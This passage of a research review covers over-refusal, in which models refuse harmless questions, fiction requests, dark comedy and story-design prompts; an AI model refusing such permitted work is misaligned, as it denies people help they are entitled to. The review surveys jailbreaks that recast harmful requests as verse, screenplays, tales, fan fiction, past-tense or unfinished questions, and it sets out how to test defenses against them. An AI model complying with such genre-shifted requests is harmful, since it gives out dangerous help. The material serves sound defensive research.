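# Defending language models against harmful requests rewritten as poems, scripts and stories

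## How a change of literary form weakens refusals

Companies train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks use strings of odd characters or long lists of rules for the model to follow. A genre-shift jailbreak instead rewrites the request as verse, a screenplay, a folk tale, a diary, a game transcript or another literary form without changing its aim, so that a model trained to refuse the plain version complies.

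Researchers have tried to make models refuse harmful requests more consistently across literary forms by adding new forms to the training data, rewriting existing safety examples in other styles, and training the model's internal activations directly. Which of these methods can work depends largely on why refusals fail.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an answer judged harmful. The judges are mostly other language models that follow a written rubric, and people check a sample of their judgments.

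### How models learn to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. This includes poems, plays, diaries and fan fiction as well as news and manuals. A pretrained model will continue almost any text in the same manner as it began, and has no particular tendency to refuse.

Developers add that tendency afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example requests with good answers and adjust its parameters to make those answers more probable. Some of these examples are refusal data, which pair harmful requests with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional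 training replaces much of the human comparison with a model's judgments based on a list of written principles. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, note that all these methods expose the model to prompts and responses that carry some signal of preferred behavior.

Safety training uses a finite set of harmful requests, presumably most of them in plain prose. It doesn't give the model a definition of harm to apply to every input, so the model's tendency to refuse has to carry over to requests that look different.

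### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why refusal training often does not carry over to requests written in a different form. Most later work on literary jailbreaks starts from these explanations.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and follow kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text characters. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered encoded requests that they refused in English. Both models had evidently learned during pretraining to read Base64 and follow instructions in it, but the safety data probably contained no harmful requests in that encoding. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*,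 a 2026 paper, describes the same problem as overfitting, in which the model fits the patterns in the comparatively small set of safety data and misses unfamiliar ones.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. An attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would violate the first two objectives. For instance, the attacker may tell the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and refusals rarely come after such an opening in the pretraining data. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

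Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts in the study, including all 32 that the team had taken from the developers' own safety testing. The models tested are long obsolete, but the argument about scale remains more relevant than the success rates. Making a model larger does not remove competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. It may worsen mismatched generalization, because a larger model can handle new kinds of text that the safety data must then cover. Both explanations remain inferences, since outside researchers cannot inspect the safety data of commercial models, but they are supported by their success in predicting which new attacks would work.

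Literary form could weaken refusals in two ways. Verse is common in pretraining data but probably rare in refusal training data. A request to finish a scene or interpret a story also gives the model a legitimate task, which it would leave undone by refusing.

### The form of the request and the form of the answer

Studies of literary jailbreaks often mix two changes. In one, the user writes the request in a literary form, such as a poem, and the model may well reply in ordinary prose. In the other, the user asks for output in a literary form, such as a screenplay. The request can be a few plain sentences, and the harmful material appears in what the characters do and say.

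A model that has learned to refuse harmful poems has learned to recognize harm in text it reads. But when a user asks in prose for a harmful screenplay, the prompt contains no screenplay, so the model has to foresee what the scene would contain or stop partway through writing it. Changing the form of both the request and the answer can also weaken refusals more than changing either one alone. In the Base64 experiment, Wei and colleagues found that encoding the request had more effect than asking for an encoded answer, and that doing both worked best by far. Base64 is very different from literature, so this result only hints at what to expect from poems and scripts.

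### Requests in verse

For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems by hand, in English and Italian, on weapons, computer intrusion, manipulation and the loss of human control over AI systems. Each poem expresses its request through imagery and ends with an explicit instruction. The team sent every poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine providers at their default safety settings. Three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) judged the answers by majority vote, and five people labeled 600 outputs as a check. The average attack success rate was 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to all 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano to none.

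The second half of the study is better evidence than the twenty hand-written poems, which are a small sample written by people trying to get past the models' refusals. The team took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn them into verse. DeepSeek-R1 followed one fixed set of instructions, with five of the hand-written poems as style examples. Across the 25 models, the prompts had an ASR of 8.08% in prose and 43.07% in verse.

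Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster DW that the gap between 62% and 43% suggests people still write better poetry than machines (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025). He may be right, but the hand-written poems cover a narrower and different set of subjects than the 1,200 conversions, so the gap could also reflect the choice of subjects. Only the conversions have a matched prose figure for comparison.

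The effect of verse also varied widely between providers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 9.90% in prose to 72.04% in verse for DeepSeek's models, and from 8.86% to 65.76% for Google's. OpenAI's rose from 1.76% to 8.71%, and Anthropic's from 2.11% to 5.24%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers slightly less often in verse (0.60%) than in prose (2.27%). The word "universal" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, though the other 24 of the 25 models did get worse.

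Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models in a family tended to refuse more, and suggested that a small model may fail to work out what the poem is asking for. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern on the converted prompts, with ASRs of 6.14% for GPT-5, 3.73% for the mini version and 1.47% for nano. However, the three Gemini 2.5 models are almost level, and among the Claude models the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the larger Opus 4.1. If the suggestion is right for some models, a low ASR is harder to interpret, because the judges count a harmless, confused answer as safe, just as they do a refusal. A model can therefore score well without having recognized any harm.

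Rewriting a request as verse also changes its vocabulary and tends to remove the blunt words that mark it as harmful, so the verse form itself may account for only part of the effect. Sorokoletova and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the poetry study's, tested this on one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, which had an ASR of 10.44% on prose prompts and 46.92% on their verse counterparts. They took 30 pairs of prompts and added or removed one poetic device at a time. Removing rhyme moved 5 of the 30 poems toward refusal. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers, but in all seven cases the cause was that a rhyming word had replaced a telltale one. No single device was necessary or sufficient. With so few pairs, the evidence is suggestive at most, but it points to refusals that depend partly on particular words, as one would expect from mismatched generalization.

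A change of style can weaken refusals even without a literary form. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful prompts in eleven emotional tones, such as fearful, curious or polite, and tried them on 16 models. On prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, the ASR for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 10.5% to 63.0%. When GPT-4.1 first rewrote the prompts in a neutral tone, the ASR fell to 14.0%. So Llama could still refuse most of these requests once the style was removed, although GPT-4.1 may also have softened some of them.

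### Stories that call for interpretation

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, the same Italian group (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) worked harmful material into the plots of 40 short science-fiction stories. The prompt then asks the model to analyze the story's structure using the method of Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who described Russian folktales as sequences of recurring plot functions. A model that does this thoroughly restates and elaborates on the harmful material. The team tested the 25 models from the poetry study plus Gemini 3 Pro Preview and reported an ASR of 71.3%. Rates by provider ranged from 47.5% for Anthropic's models to about 91% for Qwen's and Meta's.

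The 71.3% for tales and the 62% for poems do not show that tales are the stronger attack, because the requests differ and the results include no prose baseline for the tales. There is also some doubt about what the tales' average covers, because the figures in its table are described as those of the ten most successful prompts. More importantly, the tales give the model both a story and a scholarly assignment that competes with refusing. Bisconti and colleagues set out to test the assignment as much as the story, so the result is weak evidence about narrative form alone.

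The same caution applies to the largest of these tests. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) again started from the AILuminate prompts and had a model rewrite them by five methods. One uses the tales, and the others use bureaucratic language, a fragmented text for the reader to reconstruct, a theological dispute, and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each includes an interpretive task that leads toward the harmful content. Across 31 models, the plain prompts had an ASR of 3.84%, while the ASR for the rewritten prompts ranged from 36.83% for stream of consciousness to 64.68% for the theological dispute.

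The scoring probably raises these rates, because the judge models were instructed to label an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. That rule applied to both plain and rewritten prompts, but a long interpretive answer leaves more room for uncertainty than a one-line refusal. Still, the rule can hardly account for a gap of more than 30 points.

Providers again differed widely. Anthropic's models had the lowest ASR on the rewritten prompts, at 16.73%, followed by MiniMax's at 29.24%. OpenAI's and Qwen's were around 42%, and several providers were above 65%. OpenAI's average combines commercial models with lower ASRs, such as GPT-5.4 at 30.2%, and open-weight models with higher ones, such as GPT-OSS 20B at 59.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 73.2%.

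Five models took part in both the poetry study and the benchmark, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Model | Prose (%) | Converted poems (%) | Hand-written poems (%) | Humanities rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 10 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8 | 8.9 | 50 | 55.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 23.3 | 65 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 43.4 | 70 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 | 49.6 | 70 | 61.5 |

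The first three columns of figures come from Bisconti and colleagues and the last from Galisai and colleagues, who used partly different judges. There were only 20 hand-written poems, so each one changes a model's score by five percentage points. Even so, a good result on one literary form, or even on one way of producing that form, was a poor guide to the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to almost none of the converted poems but to a quarter of the humanities rewrites. GPT-OSS 120B would have seemed robust if tested only on prose, and fairly robust if tested only on converted verse.

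The newest commercial models in the benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from the first half of 2026. Evidence on their successors mostly concerns jailbreaks in general. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It tests four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree. This is stricter than requiring a majority of three, so its success rates are not comparable with those above.

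In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic describes the model's handling of prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias as comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR of any model in the humanities benchmark, 9.2%. The comparison does not establish that Sonnet 5 would have the same ASR, because good behavior on ordinary prompts failed to predict behavior on the rewritten ones.

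### Requests for fan fiction

*Voices Across Registers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that ask the model to write the literary text, whereas the earlier experiments put that text in the prompt. The study used twelve subgenres, which it calls registers, from Archive of Our Own, a large public archive of fan fiction. For each harmful behavior, GPT-5.4-mini received five passages from one subgenre and wrote a short prompt requesting a scene of that kind with the behavior at its climax. The 290 behaviors came from two standard benchmarks. The targets were six small open-weight models plus Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

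The mean attack success rate over the twelve registers was 0.731, against 0.278 for six older jailbreak templates. Screenplay was the strongest register, and the "enemies to lovers" romance plot was the weakest. Most of the older templates are also fictional in some way, and their rate does not measure how often these models answer a plain harmful request.

Longer prompts might explain part of the difference, so Luo and colleagues also lengthened the older templates to match their own prompts. The ratio between the two success rates, averaged across models, fell from 3.11 to 2.21. Length therefore matters, but the registers were still clearly more successful. The team also combined each older template with the registers. A register with no template had a success rate of 0.769, and only one of the six templates clearly improved on that, so most of the effect came from asking for a certain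 kind of scene.

The absolute figures are less trustworthy than the comparison. Four judge models rated every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if two of the four voted that it was, which is a lenient rule. Any two judges agreed only about half the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. The registers' advantage was also uneven across models. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro they scored 0.567, barely above the older templates' 0.533.

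The study tested two existing defenses, neither of which retrains the model. Self-Reminder adds a short safety reminder to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt with random changes to individual characters, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote.

| Defense | ASR, fan-fiction registers | ASR, older templates | Ratio, averaged over models |
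|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.278 | 3.11 |
| Self-Reminder | 0.337 | 0.080 | 6.31 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.479 | 0.132 | 6.75 |

Both defenses helped against requests for fan fiction. Self-Reminder cut the success rate of these prompts by more than half and SmoothLLM cut it by about a third, though on average between a third and a half of the attacks still got through. The success rate of the older templates fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio in the last column rose for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro under Self-Reminder. Luo and colleagues stress this ratio and conclude that both defenses make the imbalance worse. That is true in relative terms, but the absolute rates show how often attacks on the defended model succeed. The ratio can rise even when almost nothing gets through. With SmoothLLM on Llama 3.2 3B, the fan-fiction ASR dropped from 0.664 to 0.033 while the ratio went up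 from 3.63 to 5.50.

Luo and colleagues doubt that training models on harmful fan-fiction requests paired with refusals would be enough. Each of these registers belongs to a community with millions of stories, nearly all of them harmless from a safety standpoint. A model that learned to treat the register itself as a warning sign would refuse many people who only want help with a story. This is called over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. To avoid it, a model would have to distinguish dangerous scenes from innocent ones in the same register, often from prompts that look much alike.

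## What a fair test on an unseen form requires

A defense trained on harmful poems should lower the attack success rate on other harmful poems. To find out whether it also protects against screenplays or diaries, researchers have to keep those forms out of the training data and then test the model on them.

### Leaving one form out

In leave-one-form-out testing, a team collects harmful requests in several literary forms, trains the model on all the forms but one, and measures the ASR on the form it left out. It then repeats the process, starting from the original model each time, until it has left out every form once. With six forms, this takes six training runs, plus a seventh on all six for comparison. The repetition is needed because a defense might do well on haiku and fail on game transcripts, and a team that held out only one of them would miss the difference.

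Security researchers use this design with families of attack in place of literary forms. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluates AdvGuard, a detector for prompts that try to make a model reveal its system prompt. In each round, the team left one of four attack families out of training and tested the detector on it. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks from the unseen family, with no false alarms. But the attacks in all four families have the same goal, so the detector may have needed only to recognize that goal. Harmful requests written as poems or screenplays have many goals, which probably makes the task harder.

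Results also depend on how closely the held-out form resembles the training forms. Going from sonnets to haiku is near transfer, since both are short, broken into lines and full of imagery. Going from verse to screenplay is far transfer, because a screenplay has characters, dialogue and scene directions, and users often ask the model to write one instead of putting one in the prompt. There is no agreed measure of this distance, so a study has to list the forms it trained on. If the training set contains sonnets, ballads and limericks, testing on haiku measures only near transfer. To test far transfer, the team would have to leave all verse out of the training set.

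The word "unseen" can obscure this difference. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defenses that adapt after observing a few examples of each jailbreak strategy. All of them reduced the ASR on attacks the paper calls out-of-distribution, but these were new variants of strategies the defenses had already observed, so the result is evidence of near transfer only.

### The transfer fraction

The ASR on a held-out form is hard to interpret alone, because some forms are harder to defend against even when they are in the training data. The transfer fraction takes this into account. For a form g, it is

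transfer fraction = (base ASR − ASR without g in training) / (base ASR − ASR with g in training)

All three rates are for harmful requests in form g, and the base ASR is the rate before the defense is applied. Suppose the base ASR is 50%, training on every form including g lowers the ASR to 5%, and training on every form except g lowers it to 30%. The fraction is 20/45, or about 0.44, so training on the other forms gave a little under half the protection of training that included g. A fraction of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means full transfer. The fraction is negative if training on the other forms raised the ASR on g.

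The fraction combines the sampling errors of three rates. With 300 requests in each test, the standard errors of the rates in the example are about 2.9 percentage points for the base model, 1.3 with g and 2.6 without it. If the three samples are independent, the fraction has a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.58. With 100 requests, the interval is 0.21 to 0.68, and with 1,000 it is 0.37 to 0.52. Using the same requests for all three models usually narrows the interval. Adding requests narrows it more than sampling more answers to each request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that precision depended mainly on the number of requests, because most of the variation was between requests.

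The fraction is almost useless when the base ASR is low. If the three rates are 10%, 5% and 8%, the fraction is 0.40, but with 300 requests its interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.2. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models averaged under 10% on the converted poems in the study by Bisconti and colleagues, so they would be poor subjects for this test. The fraction also hides a weak defense. If the ASR falls from 50% to 45% whether or not g is in training, the fraction is 1, though the model is almost as vulnerable as before. Studies should therefore report the three rates along with the fraction.

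### Other reasons for a lower success rate

A model may refuse a harmful screenplay because the same request appeared as a poem during training. In that case it has learned the topic, and the result shows little about whether the defense works on new forms. The usual precaution is to use different requests for training and testing. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses 100 HarmBench requests for training and another 100 for testing, but both sets use the same kind of jailbreak. A test on an unseen form needs both the requests and the form to be new.

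*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found an extreme case of shared topics in a published set of attacks. The prompts all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so a detector could have scored well by recognizing that request. The team rebuilt the set with 850 distinct requests and also ran them without the added strings. Similarly, a study of literary forms can also run every test request in plain prose to show how many the model refuses on topic alone.

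Extra refusal data might also make a model more cautious, whatever forms the data includes. A good control is a second model trained on the same number of additional refusals, all in plain prose. If its ASR on screenplays falls just as far, the literary examples helped no more than the plain ones. For the same reason, a team that leaves out one form should add more examples of the others, so that every model trains on the same amount of data.

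Some rewritten prompts add a task as well as a new style. Galisai and colleagues, for example, attached interpretive assignments to their humanities rewrites. A defense that works on these prompts may have taught the model to refuse the assignment. To separate the effect of the style from that of the assignment, a test needs four versions of each request: prose and story, each with and without the assignment. This is easier when researchers have labeled the parts of each prompt. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, a 2026 study, labels the persona, scenario, request, task, rules and answer cue in each role-play prompt.

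Literary prompts also tend to be longer than plain ones, which is why Luo and colleagues lengthened the older templates in their comparison. A test of a defense would control for length by padding the plain request with harmless text until it is as long as the poem or script. The harmless literary prompts should be just as long, in case the model has learned to refuse long prompts.

Finally, two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, because the order of the examples and other details are random. Each held-out form needs its own run, so an apparent difference between haiku and diaries may be partly due to chance. In the worked example, changing the ASR without g by five points changes the transfer fraction by 0.11. Repeating each run with several random seeds estimates this variation, though it leaves out differences between pretraining runs.

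### Errors by the judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges on answers that people had already labeled. One dataset contained 330 answers, with outright refusals removed. The judge from JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of them, but people had labeled only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successful attacks as successful. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels on 95.2% and had the fewest false positives.

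The judges also differ in what they count as success. One of the six, JailbreakRadar, can count an answer as successful when its harmful content is indirect, incomplete or fictionalized. This could decide the result when a model writes a scene, though it matters little when the model gives plain instructions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. If a judge catches a share TPR of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the rest, the expected result is

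measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

In their example, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of errors on the two models, so one appears to have an ASR of 46% and the other 60%.

If the judge has the same error rates on all three models in a transfer test, its errors cancel, because they multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, TPR − FPR. They don't cancel if the model trained without g has its own way of evading a request, such as writing a tame scene that the judge mistakes for compliance. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from every model, but wrongly flags 15% of the other answers from the model trained without g and only 5% from the other two models. The measured fraction then drops from 0.44 to 0.26, though no model's behavior has changed. Chouldechova and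 colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and jailbreak method. Here that would mean having people check a sample of answers from every model in every literary form.

The number of attempts also has to be the same throughout. Some studies count an attack as successful if any of several answers is harmful, which can greatly raise the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly variable, and recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. In the worked example, if every request had the same chance of succeeding, counting the worst of ten answers would raise the three rates to about 99.9%, 40% and 97%, and lower the transfer fraction from 0.44 to about 0.05.

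### Harmless poems, scripts and stories

A model that refuses every screenplay has an attack success rate of zero on screenplays. If it does so whether or not it was trained on screenplays, its transfer fraction is a perfect 1. The test therefore needs to include harmless screenplays, since only they can show that the model refuses requests it should answer.

A test with only harmful requests can miss large differences in how often models comply with harmless ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two versions of the same safety data, one with a stock refusal followed by an explanation and the other with the explanation alone. Both models complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the model trained with stock refusals complied with 39%, and the model trained on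 explanations alone complied with 71%.

Safety and over-refusal often rise together. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between how safe models were on harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless borderline ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within single models when they altered internal activations in eleven ways associated with refusal. Each alteration raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in parallel. So a drop in attack success rate on an unseen form might mean only that the model has become more likely to refuse any prompt.

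The harmless prompts need to match the harmful ones closely. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammar and output format, and places both in the same role-play prompt. A literary version would pair each harmful poem with a harmless poem on the same subject, in the same verse form and at about the same length, and do the same for scripts and stories. The held-out form needs these pairs too, because training on harmful sonnets may lead a model to refuse harmless haiku.

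Measuring over-refusal also requires a different judge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that a classifier that looks for harmful content will correctly label the refusal of a harmless request as safe, and so miss the error. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" is also unreliable. Jordan found that this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from two judge models, because GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the method gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%.

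Counting only refusals misses a defense's milder effects on harmless requests. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports that six models declined to discuss restricted books in only 0.07% of 40,800 tests, but used cautionary language 8 to 15 percentage points more often for these books than for unrestricted ones. A defended model might likewise write a harmless murder ballad as requested but attach a warning.

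### Existing tests of over-refusal

XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), is among the most widely used tests of whether models refuse safe requests. It has 250 safe questions in ten groups of 25, each worded to resemble an unsafe request. Some use words with two meanings, as in killing a Python process, and others ask about violence in video games or private details of fictional characters. Another 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, are there to identify models that answer everything. Röttger and colleagues distinguish full refusals from partial ones, where the model both refuses and answers. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%.

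CoCoNot covers more reasons for declining a request. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes its 26 subcategories, which fall into five groups: unsafe requests, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks the model cannot do, and requests that treat the model as a person. The test set has 1,000 requests that a model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Only the 379 measure over-refusal, and many of the 1,000 are unrelated to harm.

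Neither benchmark distinguishes well between recent commercial models. In August 2026, Jordan ran harmless prompts from several benchmarks on six of these models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Lowest refusal rate (%) | Highest refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2 | 32.8 |
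| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2 | 45.2 |

These figures count only refusals the model itself wrote. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's separate input classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. Retraining the model would not affect those blocks, so a test of a defense has to count them separately. The small open-weight models in most defense experiments still refuse many XSTest questions, as Kim and Kim's results show, so the benchmark remains useful for testing them.

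A more basic limitation of XSTest for literary forms is that every prompt is a one-sentence question in English. Some are about films or games, but none is a poem, script or story. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that unnecessary refusals were especially common in complex, multi-turn conversations, so short questions may well understate the problem for longer creative work. Röttger and colleagues also suggest that it may be worth refusing some harmless requests about fiction to block simple jailbreaks. That may be reasonable for a general assistant, but it would mostly affect people who write fiction.

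The safety tests for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, come closer to a matched design. One set contains 2,000 harmful prompts written like jailbreaks and 250 harmless prompts that also have an adversarial style. But with only 250 prompts, a refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way, and splitting them among several literary forms would leave very few for each.

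No public benchmark appears designed to measure refusals of harmless creative writing requests. The closest is perhaps *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which rates AI tools on twenty tasks in designing interactive stories and also records refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused four of its harmless prompts because a safety filter misclassified them as prohibited cybersecurity content, and several further attempts also failed. These observations are incidental, and the benchmark has no matched harmful prompts for comparison.

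Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) complained that the models of the time would not help with sexually suggestive material, dark humor or offensive jokes. One said that a model had refused to write anything dark, apparently because it took the request as a sign of suicidal thoughts. A benchmark whose harmless set contained only love poems and bedtime stories would miss these refusals, so the set also needs murder ballads, heist scripts and war diaries.

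## Adding one new form to the refusal data

When a model refuses a harmful request in prose but answers it in another form, the most direct remedy is to add requests in that form to the refusal data. Two experiments show how well this can work, one with harmful questions put in the past tense and the other with harmful questions left unfinished. Both changes are much smaller than turning a request into a poem or a screenplay.

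### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that many models of the time refused a harmful request but answered when asked how people used to do the same thing. They rewrote 100 requests from JailbreakBench in the past tense, up to 20 times each, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 74% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, where a single attempt was enough for 57% of the requests. These models are now obsolete, but Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, reports that past-tense rewording still works on recent image generators.

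The two researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse such questions. They used 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each followed by the same one-sentence refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. To stop the model from refusing everything, they mixed in ordinary conversations from a public dataset. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

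| Share of refusals in the training data | ASR, past tense (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

Every mix contained the same 394 refusals. Their share rose because the number of ordinary conversations fell from about 19,000 to about 900, so over-refusal grew as the model saw fewer examples of normal help. The 2% mix is the best evidence that the model learned something specific about harmful questions in the past tense. Its ASR fell by 50 points, while over-refusal rose by three points, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests. The zero ASR in the last row is much weaker evidence, because that model also refused most of the harmless requests.

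These figures are imprecise because the test half has only 50 requests. An observed ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The 74% is the earlier result for all 100 requests, so the starting rate for the test half may have been different. But even if the attack had succeeded on every request in the training half, the test half would have started at 48%, and the 2% mix would still have halved that rate.

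The harmful test questions covered topics that were not in the training data, but they were all in the past tense, like those in training. The result suggests that a few hundred harmful sonnets might teach a model to refuse sonnets on other subjects, although verse varies far more than a verb tense does. It provides no evidence on whether the sonnets would also help against screenplays. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could have run a small test of transfer between forms, because they had already rewritten the same requests in the future tense, with an ASR of 25% on the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they report no future-tense results for the fine-tuned models. They also report none for harmless questions about the past, so a student asking how medieval armies took castles might be refused more often than the table suggests.

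They attribute the original weakness to the lack of past-tense requests in the refusal data. Refusal training does carry over from English to other languages. They suggest this happens because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages, whereas different tenses need distinct representations. They did not examine the model's activations to check this.

### Unfinished sentences

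In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) came closer to testing a defense on unseen forms. They replaced the question mark at the end of a harmful question with a comma and usually added a few words that call for a continuation. They sorted these cues into nine kinds, including cues for a method, an example, a numbered step or a source. Models tended to finish the sentence, including the harmful content, and refuse only afterwards. On 210 questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an attack success rate (ASR) of 32.9% when the question was complete and 57.9% when it was unfinished.

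The team fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts paired with refusals, to teach it to break off and refuse at once. Each prompt ended in a bare comma, a cue for an example, or a cue for a method. Training covered two of the nine kinds of cue and left the other seven for testing. The training requests came from a different dataset than the test questions.

Even the cues in the training data gave mixed results. Llama refused more often and earlier after the method cue, but hardly changed after the example cue. It clearly improved on only one of the seven unseen kinds of cue, the numbered step. The changes on the others were small, and Kim and colleagues describe most of them as for the worse, with more harmful answers and later refusals. They plot these changes by cue but discuss them without giving numbers, and mention no repeated training runs, so some of the small declines may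 be noise.

Results improved more on complete questions than on unfinished ones, although the training data contained no complete questions. On Qwen3-4B, refusals came sooner, but the ASR rose and the quality of the text declined.

These results are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear. The team did not train a model on all nine kinds of cue, so a transfer fraction cannot be calculated. That comparison matters because results on the example cue barely improved even though it was in the training data. Poor results on the unseen cues may therefore come from weak training as much as from poor transfer.

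The scoring is also lenient, because any harmfulness score above zero counted as a success. In a check on Llama's answers after one kind of cue, the attack success rate was 63.3% by the judge model's scores and 47.1% by human raters' scores.

Another problem is that the main tests apparently left out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Without them, a model may be more likely to treat an unfinished question as text to continue. With the template, Llama's ASR was 16.7% on complete questions and 18.2% on unfinished ones, so the weakness the training was meant to fix had almost disappeared. For Qwen3-4B, however, the template raised ASR on unfinished questions from 32.6% to 65.5%.

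The closest literary counterpart to an unfinished sentence is a prompt that supplies the opening lines of a scene and leaves the model to continue. A refusal there would also interrupt a text that has already begun. Most poems and scripts in jailbreak studies don't create this problem. The hand-written poems of Bisconti and colleagues, for instance, end with an explicit instruction, so a refusal is a natural reply. The poor results on unfinished sentences may therefore overstate how hard it is to teach a model to refuse harmful poems.

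### Surface cues as shortcuts

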